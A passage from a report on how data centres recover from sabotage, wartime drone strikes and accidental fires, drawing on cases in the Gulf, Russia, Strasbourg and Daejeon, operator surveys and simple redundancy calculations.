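The time between losses mattered greatly to customers. Those in Bahrain had about a month to copy their data and leave, while those in the UAE had 17 hours, mostly overnight, between the failures of zone 2 and zone 3. During those hours Amazon was still describing the rest of the region as normal. An attacker who can strike repeatedly can use up spare capacity faster than the owner can rebuild it, whereas two unrelated accidents would rarely come so close together.

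### Where the backups were

In both cases, the best protection for data was a second copy outside the area of damage. In Bahrain, a copy in another zone of the same region was not enough, because Amazon lost access to the whole region. Copies made by Yandex's own backup service were enough, even though strikes had hit half of the company's data centres. Customers did not necessarily need a second provider, but those who used only one had to trust that its other sites would survive.

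Customers who have a copy of their data also need computers to use it. When many customers move at once, they compete for the same spare machines, as they did in the UAE on the first day. Justin Copie, the head of a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce computing capacity is, especially for running AI models. An AI company with a checkpoint in another country might still wait months for enough chips to resume training.

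### Comparison with the $20,000 estimate

The security lead the Harrises interviewed guessed that his site would need six months to a year to recover. Amazon's regions in the Gulf have been out of normal service for longer than six months, and *Kommersant*'s source thought just the deliveries to Yandex might take that long. The security lead's estimate is therefore believable for a badly damaged data centre.

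However, he was answering a question about the loss of a key component at one site, whereas the drones caused fires and damaged several sites. In Bahrain, they returned before the company had finished its repairs. Amazon also had to deal with a continuing war, and Yandex with restrictions on imports. An owner in peacetime could let repair crews in sooner and order parts more freely, so a smaller attack might cause a much shorter outage. But a single part with a long lead time could keep an otherwise intact site closed for months.

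Customers often recovered sooner than the data centres' owners. Some Yandex users could order a taxi again within days, while the company still had no date for repairing its data centres. Most of Amazon's customers resumed work elsewhere, although its Gulf regions remained impaired. The outage may have lasted only hours or days for a customer with a good backup, but it lasted months for the owner. Amazon also lost revenue because it suspended some of its billing in the damaged regions.

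The strikes provide no evidence about the price of an attack. Iran and Ukraine attacked repeatedly, using armed forces that a private group does not have. Their success does not show that somebody with $20,000 could do the same, or that the simpler attack the Harrises' operator had in mind would work.

The wartime strikes also provide little evidence about the largest AI sites. Amazon's damaged regions provided general cloud services, and the public does not know what happened to Yandex's supercomputers. If Yandex disclosed their condition and how long they took to return to service, that would provide the closest comparison yet for a damaged AI training site.

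## Sabotage and foiled plots in peacetime

Iran and Ukraine used armed forces against data centres. The Harrises warned of much cheaper attacks, which even one person might carry out. Individuals and small groups have cut off electricity to tens of thousands of homes at a time, but there is no well-documented case of one closing a data centre for months.

### The plot against an Amazon data centre

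In 2021 the FBI stopped a plan to bomb an Amazon data centre in Virginia. Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old from Texas, described the plan to a confidential source in January. Agents arrested him in April, after an undercover FBI employee gave him fake explosives. He pleaded guilty in June to a malicious attempt to destroy a building with an explosive, and in October a federal judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*.

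Pendley hoped to knock out about 70 per cent of the internet, but destroying one building could not have done that. When drones closed the first of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, customers who had spread their work over several zones stayed online. A bomb could still have killed workers and destroyed data that customers kept nowhere else.

The investigation ended Pendley's plan before he reached the site, so guards and fences played no part in stopping him. The case is evidence for the value of tips and police work. The head of the FBI's Dallas office called the public's reports of suspicious behaviour "key" to acting quickly. The case can't be used to check the $20,000 estimate, because Pendley never obtained a working device, and nobody knows what a real attack would have cost him or whether it would have worked.

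### The explosion at an Arizona substation

On 21 June 2026 an explosion and fire damaged a substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies electricity to a nearby data centre. A grand jury indicted a 23-year-old man on five felony charges, including arson and burglary. He is in custody on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to start on 10 March 2027. Rossmann (2026), in *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*, puts the damage at nearly $148,000.

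Rossmann gives no motive and does not mention an outage at the data centre. The suspect may have wanted to shut down the data centre, or it may just have been one of the substation's customers. If the site lost its normal supply, its batteries and generators should have taken over, but there is no public account of whether they had to.

The damage in Mesa equals the cost of a little over three hours of idle time at the Harrises' $2 billion site, which would lose $46,000 an hour. The electricity company's repair bill is a poor guide to a data centre's loss, which could be far smaller than the bill if backup power works and far larger if it fails.

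According to Rossmann, the suspect suffered burns and called emergency services himself. If the charges are true, the case illustrates why the price of a trained operator's successful attempt does not apply to everyone.

On the day of the explosion, *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say* (Weiss, 2026) reported that officers had found an electrocuted person during a welfare check. Five months later, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* (Corrado, 2026) reported an indictment concerning an explosion. Lessons drawn from the first report would therefore have been about the wrong kind of incident.

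A data centre's operator cannot post guards at a substation it does not own, but it can agree in advance with the electricity company, the police and the fire service on who will call whom and who decides when repairs may start. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* (Goldenberg, 2026) argues that police chiefs and sheriffs should take part in this planning and that the industry should support their preparation and training. Local crews will usually be first at the scene, and they may not know what depends on the damaged equipment.

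### Shots at a councillor's home

On 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of Indianapolis's city-county council who had backed a proposed data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Nobody was injured. The city's development commission had approved the project five days earlier, according to Good Morning America, and the FBI helped the local police investigate. The Washington Times (2026) reported the next day that police considered the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" and had made no arrests.

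The shooting was intimidation of a public official and could not have caused an outage, because the data centre did not exist yet. Bloomberg Government mentioned it alongside the drone strikes in the Gulf as a sign of growing danger, but the two events call for very different precautions, since a stronger building would not have protected Gibson.

Councillors, planners and building workers can become targets long before a site opens, so its owner and the police need to consider their safety from the start. Threats could also delay a project or discourage officials from approving one, though Gibson told reporters after the shooting that he still supported the data centre. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) notes that opposition to data centres was widespread in the county but had not turned violent before.

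### Blackouts in California, North Carolina and Berlin

The electricity grid has a longer history of sabotage. In April 2013 attackers damaged a large substation at Metcalf, near San Jose in California. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Repairs took 27 days and cost more than $15 million. Ten years later nobody had been charged. The company announced $100 million of security improvements, and federal regulators ordered the first mandatory physical security standard for the most important parts of the grid.

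The Metcalf attack caused serious damage but no serious outage. The grid had enough spare capacity to work around the loss, so the company could make repairs while its customers still had power. A data centre can also keep running during repairs if its spares survive the attack.

In December 2022 an attack on two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to 45,000 homes and businesses (EnergyNow, 2023). Duke Energy needed about four days to restore power to all of them. Two years later the police had not announced any arrests. In 2023 the state raised the penalties for damaging energy facilities, but longer sentences do little to deter people who do not expect to be caught.

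The two substations failed on the same evening. Planners who assume that such failures are independent will underestimate the danger from sabotage.

An arson attack in Berlin on 3 January 2026 left about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses without electricity in freezing weather. The grid operator reconnected around 7,000 households and 150 businesses before dawn the next day, according to Bernama (2026), a news agency. Two-thirds of the households still had no power two days after the attack, the German broadcaster DW reported, and the last ones got it back on 7 January. Euronews (2026) called the blackout the city's longest since the Second World War.

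The blackout also affected hospitals and disrupted railways, mobile phones and internet access. Volunteers from a federal relief agency set up emergency generators, soldiers helped to refuel them, and the Red Cross opened heated shelters. Federal prosecutors took up the investigation, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

Gulf Today's *Berlin power outage affecting 45,000 homes blamed on ‘politically motivated’ attack* (2026) reports that officials compared Berlin's January blackout to one in the southeast of the city the previous September, for which radical activists had also claimed responsibility. After the second attack, some politicians demanded more spending on protection, according to TRT World's *Power returns to Berlin after historic blackout, longest since World War II* (2026). The website Secret Berlin adds that the city already planned to move many lines underground and that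 the police were considering more video surveillance, with AI helping to monitor the footage. These were still plans and proposals in January, so they don't show that the grid became safer.

A far-left network called the Volcano Group claimed responsibility, and the authorities considered the claim credible. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports that the group complained in its statement about the energy that AI and other digital technologies consume, and presented the arson as self-defence against the destruction of the planet. According to Euronews, however, the group said its target was the fossil-fuel industry and denied wanting to cause power cuts.

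AI was one of the group's grievances, but the arson did not target a data centre. Germany's domestic intelligence agency says that groups using the Volcano name have attacked infrastructure in and around Berlin since 2011, long before the current AI boom. They probably added AI to an existing list of complaints. Most of the harm from the arson fell on households.

### Smaller attacks and other foiled plots

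Not all grid saboteurs have political aims. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in 2025 that a grand jury had indicted a man over damage to six substations in Washington state in 2022. Each attack cut off about 1,000 to 6,000 customers, and the apparent purpose was burglary, according to The Daily World's *Man indicted for destruction of Oakville power station*. A data centre next to one of those substations would have needed backup power whatever the motive, but police might not find a burglar by watching political groups.

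Several cases involved one suspect and a short or local blackout. In 2016, damage to a substation in Utah cut power to thousands of customers for about eight hours. The electricity company offered a $50,000 reward, and a grand jury later indicted a local man, as Cedar City News (2017) reported. In 2023, prosecutors charged an engineer from San Jose over damage that affected "scores" of homes and businesses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Engineer Indicted For Bombing Energy Facilities In California*.

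Police have also broken up plots against the grid before anyone lost power. Courts sentenced three men with ties to white supremacist groups to prison terms ranging from 21 months to ten years. One conviction was for conspiracy to destroy an energy facility and the others were for firearms offences, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Defendants with Ties to White Supremacy Sentenced in Connection with Plot*. As in Pendley's case, the sentences show that the authorities took the plans seriously, but not how much damage the men could have done.

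The US Energy Department counted 77 per cent more physical incidents on the grid in 2022 than in 2021, a record at the time, EnergyNow reports. The count includes vandalism and suspicious activity as well as successful sabotage, so it could rise if companies reported damaged fences more readily, even if the number of serious attacks stayed the same.

### Why a blackout in a town is different

A household usually loses power as soon as the grid fails, but a data centre has batteries and generators. The number of homes without power is therefore a poor measure of how a blackout would affect a data centre in the same district. The length of the blackout is more useful, because the backup would have to run for that long.

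| Attack | Customers who lost power | Time to restore power | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, 2013 | No major blackout | Not applicable; repairs took 27 days | No charges ten years later |
| Utah, 2016 | Thousands | About 8 hours | One man indicted |
| Moore County, 2022 | 45,000 | About 4 days | No arrest two years later |
| Berlin, 2026 | 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | Up to 4 days | Federal investigation opened |

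The IEEE guide's range is 12 to 72 hours of fuel. Twelve hours would have covered the eight-hour outage in Utah, but even a site with 72 hours would have needed a delivery to run through either of the four-day blackouts in Moore County and Berlin.

Fuel deliveries may be hard to get when many others need them. In Berlin, where it was winter, the emergency generators also needed refuelling. A fuel contract is much less useful if the supplier has promised the same lorries to hospitals and other customers, so operators need to ask which customers the supplier would serve first in a regional emergency.

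A data centre with plenty of fuel for its generators could still be unreachable if a blackout cut power to the telecoms equipment around it, as the internet failures in Berlin suggest. A training job that runs within one site might continue through such a failure, but the public would be unable to use a chatbot hosted there.

### Police warnings about data centres

American police agencies began to warn about attacks on data centres before most of the events of 2026. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, part of the Philadelphia police, is one of the country's fusion centres, where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. In December 2025 it warned other agencies in a bulletin that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in physical or computer attacks on AI data centres in the region.

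The evidence was thin. The centre expressed only "medium confidence" and acknowledged that it had no specific information about plans to attack sites near Philadelphia. It relied on news articles, a journal article and federal reports based on public sources, according to *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), though the newspaper could not independently verify the document. Some of the internet users the document described had talked about burning down data centres, but Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, also found much less alarming examples, including references to the novel *Dune* and a Facebook meme.

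The bulletin also listed disruptive but legally protected protest as an indicator of risk. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the police were demonising community opposition. A police spokesman declined to discuss the bulletin but said such assessments were not meant to treat lawful speech as criminal.

Other fusion centres issued similar warnings. One in western Pennsylvania wrote that states, criminals and extremists "may target" data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. That is true of almost any valuable building, so it does little to help an owner decide what to do. A centre in northern Virginia reported that anti-government extremists had already done some planning for attacks on data centres and other infrastructure, according to the news site SOFX. Pendley's plot would fit that description, so the report is not necessarily evidence of a newer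 plot.

The raw reports behind such warnings can also be weak evidence. Android Authority notes that the Virginia centre counts photographing or observing an AI data centre as suspicious activity. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, calls suspicious-activity reports "incredibly unreliable". As more people live near data centres or campaign against them, more will photograph them, and the number of reports could rise without any increase in danger.

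Hundreds of organisations in 42 states have formed to oppose data centre projects, according to figures in the Miami Herald. If police treat large numbers of lawful opponents as suspects, they may bury a useful tip among thousands of useless ones. They may also lose the trust of people who would otherwise report a real threat, and the FBI values such reports highly.

In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association for data centre professionals, more than half of respondents named human threats as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure, Bloomberg Government reports. Human threats include insiders as well as outsiders, and the survey measured what staff worry about, not how often attacks occur.

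### Which cases become public

A blackout across part of a city will make the news in many countries, but an attempted attack that fails at a fence may never be reported. Police may also end a plot without bringing charges, or charge a suspect with an offence that does not mention the intended target. The attempted attack that the Harrises heard about could have happened without leaving a public trace.

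Failed attempts that go unreported make attacks look rarer and more likely to succeed than they are. Nobody can calculate a success rate from a handful of trials and news stories.

It can also take time to discover who was behind an attack, and one that at first looks like the work of one or two local people may turn out to involve organised crime or a state. After an arson attack on a Starlink satellite station in Poland on 23 September 2026, police in Turkey made 85 arrests, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack against Starlink*. So many arrests in another country suggest that investigators suspected a wide network, but they do not establish who ordered the attack.

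Court records give the most reliable details, but only about people the police identified. Pendley confided in an informant, and the suspect in Arizona called for help. The people who attacked Metcalf and Moore County stayed unidentified for years. Identified offenders are therefore probably less careful than offenders in general, and their failures are weak evidence that someone as well trained as the Harrises' operator would also fail.

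## What accidental outages and operator surveys show

Accidents are better documented in public than sabotage, because after a big fire the owner has to tell customers when service will return, and official investigators may publish what went wrong. Four accidents between 2021 and 2025 show roughly how long recovery takes when nobody is trying to prevent it. Two were fires, and two were power or cooling failures that stopped a data centre for less than a day.

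### The fire in Strasbourg

On 10 March 2021, a fire broke out at a site in Strasbourg where the French cloud company OVHcloud had four working data centres. A guard received an alarm at 00:35 and firefighters arrived at 00:59, but the fire burned until 10:02, according to *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, France's industrial accident investigators. The fire destroyed one data centre and damaged four of the twelve rooms in a second. Nobody was hurt. At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites were unavailable.

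Firefighters could start work only once all four data centres had lost power, so customers in the two that had escaped the worst of the fire also went offline. OVHcloud's *Información actualizada sobre la situación en Estrasburgo* (2021) describes a gradual restart from 17 March. Two days later, smoke in a battery room forced staff to cut the power again, and services began to return only on 22 March. According to OVHcloud's *Fire at our Strasbourg Site* (2021), all the rented servers in one of the surviving buildings were working by 29 March, and 99 per cent of those in the other by 2 April. Soot caused some of the delay. More than 80 specialists cleaned up to 700 servers a day, and a single rack took seven hours to clean.

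The fire had also destroyed 14,046 servers. OVHcloud had 2,000 in stock that morning, and because it builds its own, it could raise its factory's output from 1,500 a week to more than 3,000. The remaining 12,000 took about four weeks to build instead of eight. An owner that has to queue for another firm's chips could not have replaced its servers this way. By 23 April, 44 days after the fire, OVHcloud had fully restored about 113,000 of the 120,000 affected services.

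### Which of OVHcloud's backups survived

Replacement servers arrived empty, so customers also needed copies of their data. OVHcloud's *Status and backup by service in our Strasbourg data centers (SBG)* lists what happened to each kind of copy.

Some email customers lost nothing because OVHcloud kept their data in two other French towns, and they could log in again by 3 p.m. on the day of the fire. Customers who rented whole servers could also keep backups in Roubaix, about 400 kilometres away, but they had to turn on the option and set it up themselves. The backups stored there survived.

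Backups on the Strasbourg site did much worse. For some storage, OVHcloud had kept its internal backup in the same room as the original, and the fire destroyed both. OVHcloud had spread another archive over two buildings, with 68 per cent of the data in one that survived, but it listed the whole archive as lost. The surviving pieces were probably useless without the others.

Many customers had backups on a large storage system that was almost entirely in a surviving building, but nobody could read them for 20 days, until about 30 March. A company that plans to be working again within a day needs a copy it can reach while the original site has no power.

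OVHcloud's founder, Octave Klaba, thought many customers had wrongly assumed that their contracts included backups. According to ITPro's *OVH data centre fire shows backups should be standard, founder says*, he promised to include them by default. Data Center Dynamics' *Fire could cost OVHcloud 105 million, IPO filing reveals* reports that the fire affected about 65,000 customers and could have cost the company €105 million.

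In a letter to the investigators, OVH (2022) said it would also fit automatic fire extinguishing at every site that lacked it, double the fire resistance of many walls and floors from 60 to 120 minutes, and move batteries and backup power equipment into separate buildings where possible. Local fire services had visited all its sites within four months of the fire. The company was also installing controls that would let firefighters cut the power to one zone and leave the rest running. These controls matter most for recovery, because they could have shortened the wait for customers in the surviving buildings. OVH pointed out that no rule had required it to have automatic extinguishers in Strasbourg.

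### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs computers for much of the country's government. On 26 September 2025, workers at its centre in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries from a server room to the basement to keep them safely away from the computers. A spark from one of the batteries started a fire that burned out the room. All 709 government systems in the centre stopped, and the last one came back 95 days later, according to the national AI strategy committee's reform plan (국가인공지능전략위원회, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*, 2026).

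As in Strasbourg, the outage affected many more systems than the fire destroyed. Officials initially counted 647 affected systems. The fire had destroyed 96, and staff had shut down the other 551 to protect them from heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. Two weeks after the fire, the government raised the total to 709, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. The correction suggests that the government began the recovery without a complete list of the systems it had to restore.

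| Date in 2025 | Systems restored | Share of 709 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 193 | 27% |
| 31 October | 631 | 89% |
| 14 November | 696 | 98% |
| 30 December | 709 | 100% |

The slowest system took 95 days to recover, which is the figure in the headlines. More than half of the systems returned between 9 and 31 October, so a typical one was out of service for between two and five weeks. Asia Business Daily reported that all 40 systems the government considered most important were working by the end of October. The last 13 systems to return had to move to another government centre, in Daegu, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed*.

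Reports about the backups appear to conflict. BEST Magazine found that only one of the 96 destroyed systems had no data backup. But Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, using figures from the office of a lawmaker whose party had moved from opposition to government, found that none of the 96 had disaster recovery in place.

Both can be true because disaster recovery means having a second set of computers ready to take over. A ministry with only a backup keeps its records but has to wait for other computers before it can use them.

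The G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working documents, was the only system without a backup, because it was too large and slow for the government to copy elsewhere. Asia Business Daily reports that about 191,000 people in 74 agencies lost their files. The drive held 858 terabytes, an average of only about 4.5 gigabytes per person. An official said at the end of October that there had been no significant data loss, but that statement almost certainly did not cover the G-Drive.

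Two days after the fire, South Korea's president ordered a fundamental redesign of how the government manages its information systems. When the last system was restored, the interior ministry promised stronger safety standards and disaster recovery for public data centres, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Only another serious failure or a realistic exercise will show whether the new arrangements work.

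### Two outages of about half a day

On 30 March 2025 a substation failure cut the normal electricity supply to a Yandex data centre in the company's Moscow cloud region for three hours. Two independent power lines served the site, and either could have powered it alone, but both came from that substation. Data Center Dynamics reports that diesel generators kept the network control centre and security systems running, but the cloud service went down.

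Power returned at 15:30. Yandex restored its main services by 22:22 and the whole availability zone by midnight, so a three-hour power failure caused an outage of more than eleven hours. Customers who used only that zone had no service throughout, and some who used several zones also had trouble. Yandex reported no loss of data. It promised to speed up cold restarts and to add double failures to its regular exercises. The drone strikes of October 2026 went beyond a double failure, hitting three sites.

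The other short outage, in November 2025, halted trading at CME, which runs some of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. Staff made a procedural error while maintaining the cooling system at a data centre run by CyrusOne, and a chiller failed. In their outage analysis, Donnellan and colleagues say the outage lasted 11 hours. They mention no lost data and do not say what either company changed afterwards.

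Backups can preserve the records of past trades, but they are of little use when an outage stops people from trading. Donnellan and colleagues place the CME outage in their most severe category, along with the 95-day outage in Daejeon.

### How the accidents compare with the six-month estimate

| Accident | Equipment destroyed | Recovery time | Data permanently lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVHcloud, 2021 | 14,046 servers in one building, plus some in another | Same day for some email; 44 days for 94% of services | Yes, where no usable copy survived |
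| Daejeon, 2025 | 96 systems | 95 days for the last system | Yes, including the G-Drive |
| Yandex, 2025 | None reported | Under 12 hours | None reported |
| CME, 2025 | None reported | 11 hours | None reported |

The two outages without reported damage ended within half a day. The two fires caused outages of weeks or months, but neither fire kept most services down for the six months to a year that the Harrises' security lead expected after a strike on his site.

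But he was talking about getting one facility back online, whereas OVHcloud recovered largely by moving customers out of the ruined building. It had 15 other data centres in Europe to offer them. The South Korean government had a second centre and drew on emergency funds. An AI company with a single very large site may have nowhere to move its work and would then have to wait for repairs. These accidents therefore make six months look long only for an owner with other sites.

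### What operators report about outages

The best-known survey of outages comes from the Uptime Institute, which also sells certification and advice on reliability. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) draws on 801 owners and operators who registered and answered at least one question, online or by email. They chose to take part, so they are not a random sample of the industry, and far fewer than 801 answered some questions.

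Of the 715 respondents who answered the question about outage frequency, 47 per cent said their organisation had had an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74 per cent in 2020. So large a fall is unlikely to be chance, although Uptime attributes part of it to a growing share of newer and larger data centres in the survey. Only one in ten of those who had had an outage in the latest survey rated their worst one as serious or severe. That is about 34 respondents, or one in 20 of those who answered the frequency question.

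Only 85 respondents answered the question about causes. Power problems were the most common answer, at 56 per cent, up from 45 per cent of 96 answers the year before. With so few respondents, an 11-point difference could easily arise by chance even in a random sample, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that the 2025 figure was unusually low.

Costs come from an even smaller group of 77, all of whom had had at least a significant outage.

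| Cost of the outage | 2025 (94 answers) | 2026 (77 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 43% | 29% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 37% | 52% |
| Over $1 million | 20% | 19% |

The survey is a good guide to ordinary outages but a poor one to rare, very expensive ones. Only about 15 people in 2026 reported a cost of more than $1 million, and that top band has no upper limit. An outage costing $2 million would therefore count the same as one costing $200 million, the earlier estimate for six idle months at a $2 billion site.

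Uptime also collects news reports and company statements about outages, though it rates the accuracy of this source as "poor". Of the 122 outages it recorded for 2025, 55 per cent ended within 12 hours. The Yandex and CME outages were therefore typical in length, while those caused by the two fires were unusually long. The share lasting more than 48 hours has grown for two years running, partly because more outages involved damaged cables, which take time to find and repair.

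In a separate Uptime survey of IT outages, 92 per cent of 220 respondents thought human error had contributed at least a little to their serious outages. They most often complained that staff had not followed procedures. In the 2026 annual survey, 89 per cent of respondents who had experienced an outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. Hindsight makes outages look easier to prevent, so the true share may be lower. Recovery also depends on procedures, and staff have far fewer chances to practise those for restarting a whole site.

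Many operators also overlook failures at other companies when they assess risk. Of 310 operators who described their risk assessments, 75 per cent covered physical security and 65 per cent fuel supplies, but only 39 per cent considered the wider risk from such failures. An operator that relies on a supplier, a cloud provider or a telecoms company to recover may discover the problem only during an outage.

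None of these figures is specific to AI data centres. Donnellan and colleagues have not yet focused their outage analysis on the new AI sites, because most opened recently and their designs vary. They think these sites may have more outages than others because of their scale and energy use, but the causes of failures there are still poorly understood.

### What operators worry about

In AFCOM's 2026 survey, 61 per cent of respondents ranked human threats among their top concerns. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, came second with 58 per cent. *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026) reports that human threats led the list for the first time in ten years.

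In AFCOM's 2025 survey, respondents named their top five concerns, and ransomware led with 60 per cent, Business Wire reported. If AFCOM asked the same question again, many of the 61 per cent who named human threats may have put them fourth or fifth. The figure does not show that 61 per cent considered human threats the biggest danger, although Bloomberg Government's summary implied that it did.

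Kleyman does not give the number of respondents or explain how AFCOM chose them. A note published with AFCOM's *State of the Data Center 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) describes them only as data centre professionals. Without a sample size, readers cannot judge whether a three-point lead is meaningful. AFCOM published the summary on 25 February 2026, four days before Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres, so the strikes cannot explain the result.

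A less publicised finding about supply problems is more useful for recovery. Kleyman reports that 66 per cent of respondents had continuing supply problems, and that 15 per cent had suffered outages directly because of delayed supplies. These figures describe experiences, though respondents may have differed in what they blamed on a supplier. Kleyman advises owners to find out before an incident which spare parts take longest to arrive.

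### Why accident rates do not measure the risk of attack

The substation that failed in March 2025 had been running since 1960 without a problem on that scale, and the Yandex data centre had gone 15 years without such an outage. That record would have suggested a failure less than once in a lifetime. Such a rate can help an owner plan for worn-out equipment or bad weather, but not for sabotage, because an attacker chooses the time and place. For the same reason, the risk of attack could be rising even while the outage rate reported by Uptime falls.

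Accidents are a better guide to how long recovery from an attack would take. Soot, missing backups and a shortage of servers cause the same delays whether a fire began with a faulty battery or a drone. An attack can cause further delays, such as from a police investigation or the fear of a second strike, which kept repair crews waiting in the Gulf. Recovery from an attack will therefore probably take longer than recovery from an accident that does the same damage to the same site.

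## When backup capacity works and when it fails

Backup capacity prevents an outage only if it survives whatever disabled the main equipment and can then carry the extra work. The owners of the data centres in Strasbourg and the Gulf both had backup capacity. The fire in Strasbourg still cut off customers in buildings that had escaped the worst of it, and in the Gulf, arrangements that had coped with the loss of one zone failed after the loss of a second. Engineers can calculate the odds that backup capacity will work, although they have to guess some of the numbers.

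### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose a data centre has two power supplies, either of which can run the whole site, and each is out of action 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If nothing connects their failures, both are out for 1 per cent of 1 per cent of the time:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent

That is 53 minutes a year, a hundredth of the downtime with one supply.

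Supplies on the same site usually have something in common, though, and a flood or fire might stop both. Suppose such events cause 5 per cent of each supply's downtime. They then stop both supplies for 5 per cent of 1 per cent of the time, or 0.05 per cent. Each supply is also out for 0.95 per cent of the time for reasons of its own, and those separate failures overlap for about 0.009 per cent of the time. The total is:

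(0.05 × 0.01) + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00059, or about 0.06 per cent

The site now has no power for about five hours a year, six times as long as before, and shared events account for 85 per cent of that. If five hours is too long, the owner could add a third supply beside the other two or move the second one further away.

| Arrangement | Time with no supply | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two supplies, no shared causes | 0.01% | 0.9 |
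| Two supplies, 5% of downtime shared | 0.059% | 5.2 |
| Three adjacent supplies, 5% shared by all three | 0.050% | 4.4 |
| Two supplies further apart, 1% shared | 0.020% | 1.7 |

A third supply helps little because an event that stops the first two will probably stop it too. Separating the two existing supplies removes two-thirds of the downtime if it cuts the share of failures that affect both from 5 to 1 per cent.

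Spare generators placed beside the main ones are still useful against ordinary breakdowns. If a site needs four generators and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing to start, the chance of having too few is about 3.9 per cent with no spare, 0.1 per cent with one and 0.002 per cent with two. But if there is also a 0.05 per cent chance that a single event stops the whole row, the chance of having too few with two spares rises to about 0.05 per cent, and a third spare would barely reduce it.

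The Yandex outage of March 2025 was a common-cause failure of this kind, because both of the site's power lines came from one substation. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Yandex data center experienced major outage caused by support substation*, the company's engineers considered the location favourable because it was as close as possible to a generator and a reliable supplier. The location probably made ordinary power cuts rarer, but a third line from the same substation would have failed with the other two.

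Two buildings hundreds of kilometres apart can still stop working at the same time if they rely on the same control plane, the software that manages a cloud company's machines and directs work to them. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* warns about dependence on control planes.

Distance also slows communication. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through optical fibre, so a database that confirms each change with a copy 1,000 kilometres away waits at least 10 milliseconds for the round trip. Cloud companies therefore tend to keep a region's zones fairly close together and use distant regions for copies that can lag slightly behind.

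The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that shared events cause 5 per cent of the downtime. At 20 per cent, both supplies would be out for 0.21 per cent of the time, ten times as long as at 1 per cent. An owner can rarely measure this share because shared failures are so infrequent. At 5 per cent, a supply that fails four times a year would have one shared failure every five years, and by then the owner may have replaced half the equipment.

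Sabotage makes the estimate worse, because an attacker who wants to stop a site has a reason to disable the backup too. If half of all downtime affected both supplies at once, the second supply would only halve the time without power. Nobody has the data to say what proportion of downtime from attacks would affect both.

### How many sites a company can afford to lose

Whole data centres can also back each other up if they have enough spare capacity. If a company has six equal sites and loses one, the other five can do all the work only if the company normally uses no more than five-sixths (83 per cent) of its total capacity. In general, a company with n equal sites that wants to survive the loss of k can use at most (n − k) ÷ n of its capacity.

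| Sites lost out of six | Most capacity it can normally use | Work left over if it was using 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | None |
| Two | 67% | 17% |
| Three | 50% | 38% |

Meduza reports that Yandex's drills shut down only one of its six sites. A company using 80 per cent of its capacity would pass that drill. If it then lost three sites, it would have no capacity to run more than a third of its work, however well the staff had learned the procedure.

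The 80 per cent is only an illustration, but Yandex's notices suggest that the company had little spare capacity. After the first strike, it moved work to other facilities, which were operating normally. The same day, it also warned that customers might be unable to create new resources and advised them to move their work elsewhere (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). After the third strike, it said its remaining resources were unstable and advised customers to use any other recovery plans they had (ServerNews, 2026, *«Яндекс» предупредила о полной остановке работы ЦОД во Владимире из-за атаки БПЛА*).

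Real companies have to adjust these percentages. Sites differ in size, so a plan to survive losing one must allow for losing the largest. The limit also applies at the busiest hour of the day, and a company that uses 65 per cent of its capacity on average may use 90 per cent in the evening. The spare machines must also suit the work, since ordinary servers cannot replace GPUs. The number of sites can be uncertain too. Antoniuk counts five Yandex data centres, while Meduza counts six. With five, the limits would be 80 per cent for the loss of one and 40 per cent for the loss of three.

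Growth also uses up spare capacity. Puzyrevskiy reports in *Infrastructure updates* that demand for virtual processors on Yandex's cloud rose by 29.6 per cent in the year to the first half of 2025. At that rate, a company using 65 per cent of its capacity would be using 84 per cent a year later and could no longer survive the loss of one site in six. Yandex opened a new zone as demand grew. A company that adds customers faster than it adds sites has to check often whether it could still survive losing a site.

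### What drills can test

Some companies switch off a working data centre on purpose, because a calculation cannot show whether the software will move the work correctly or whether staff know what to do. Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, had done this for five years when one of its engineers described the experience at a conference (Lalak, 2025). Its staff test whether the remaining sites have enough capacity for the most important services, and map which systems depend on which others. They also practise physically shutting down the servers and starting them again.

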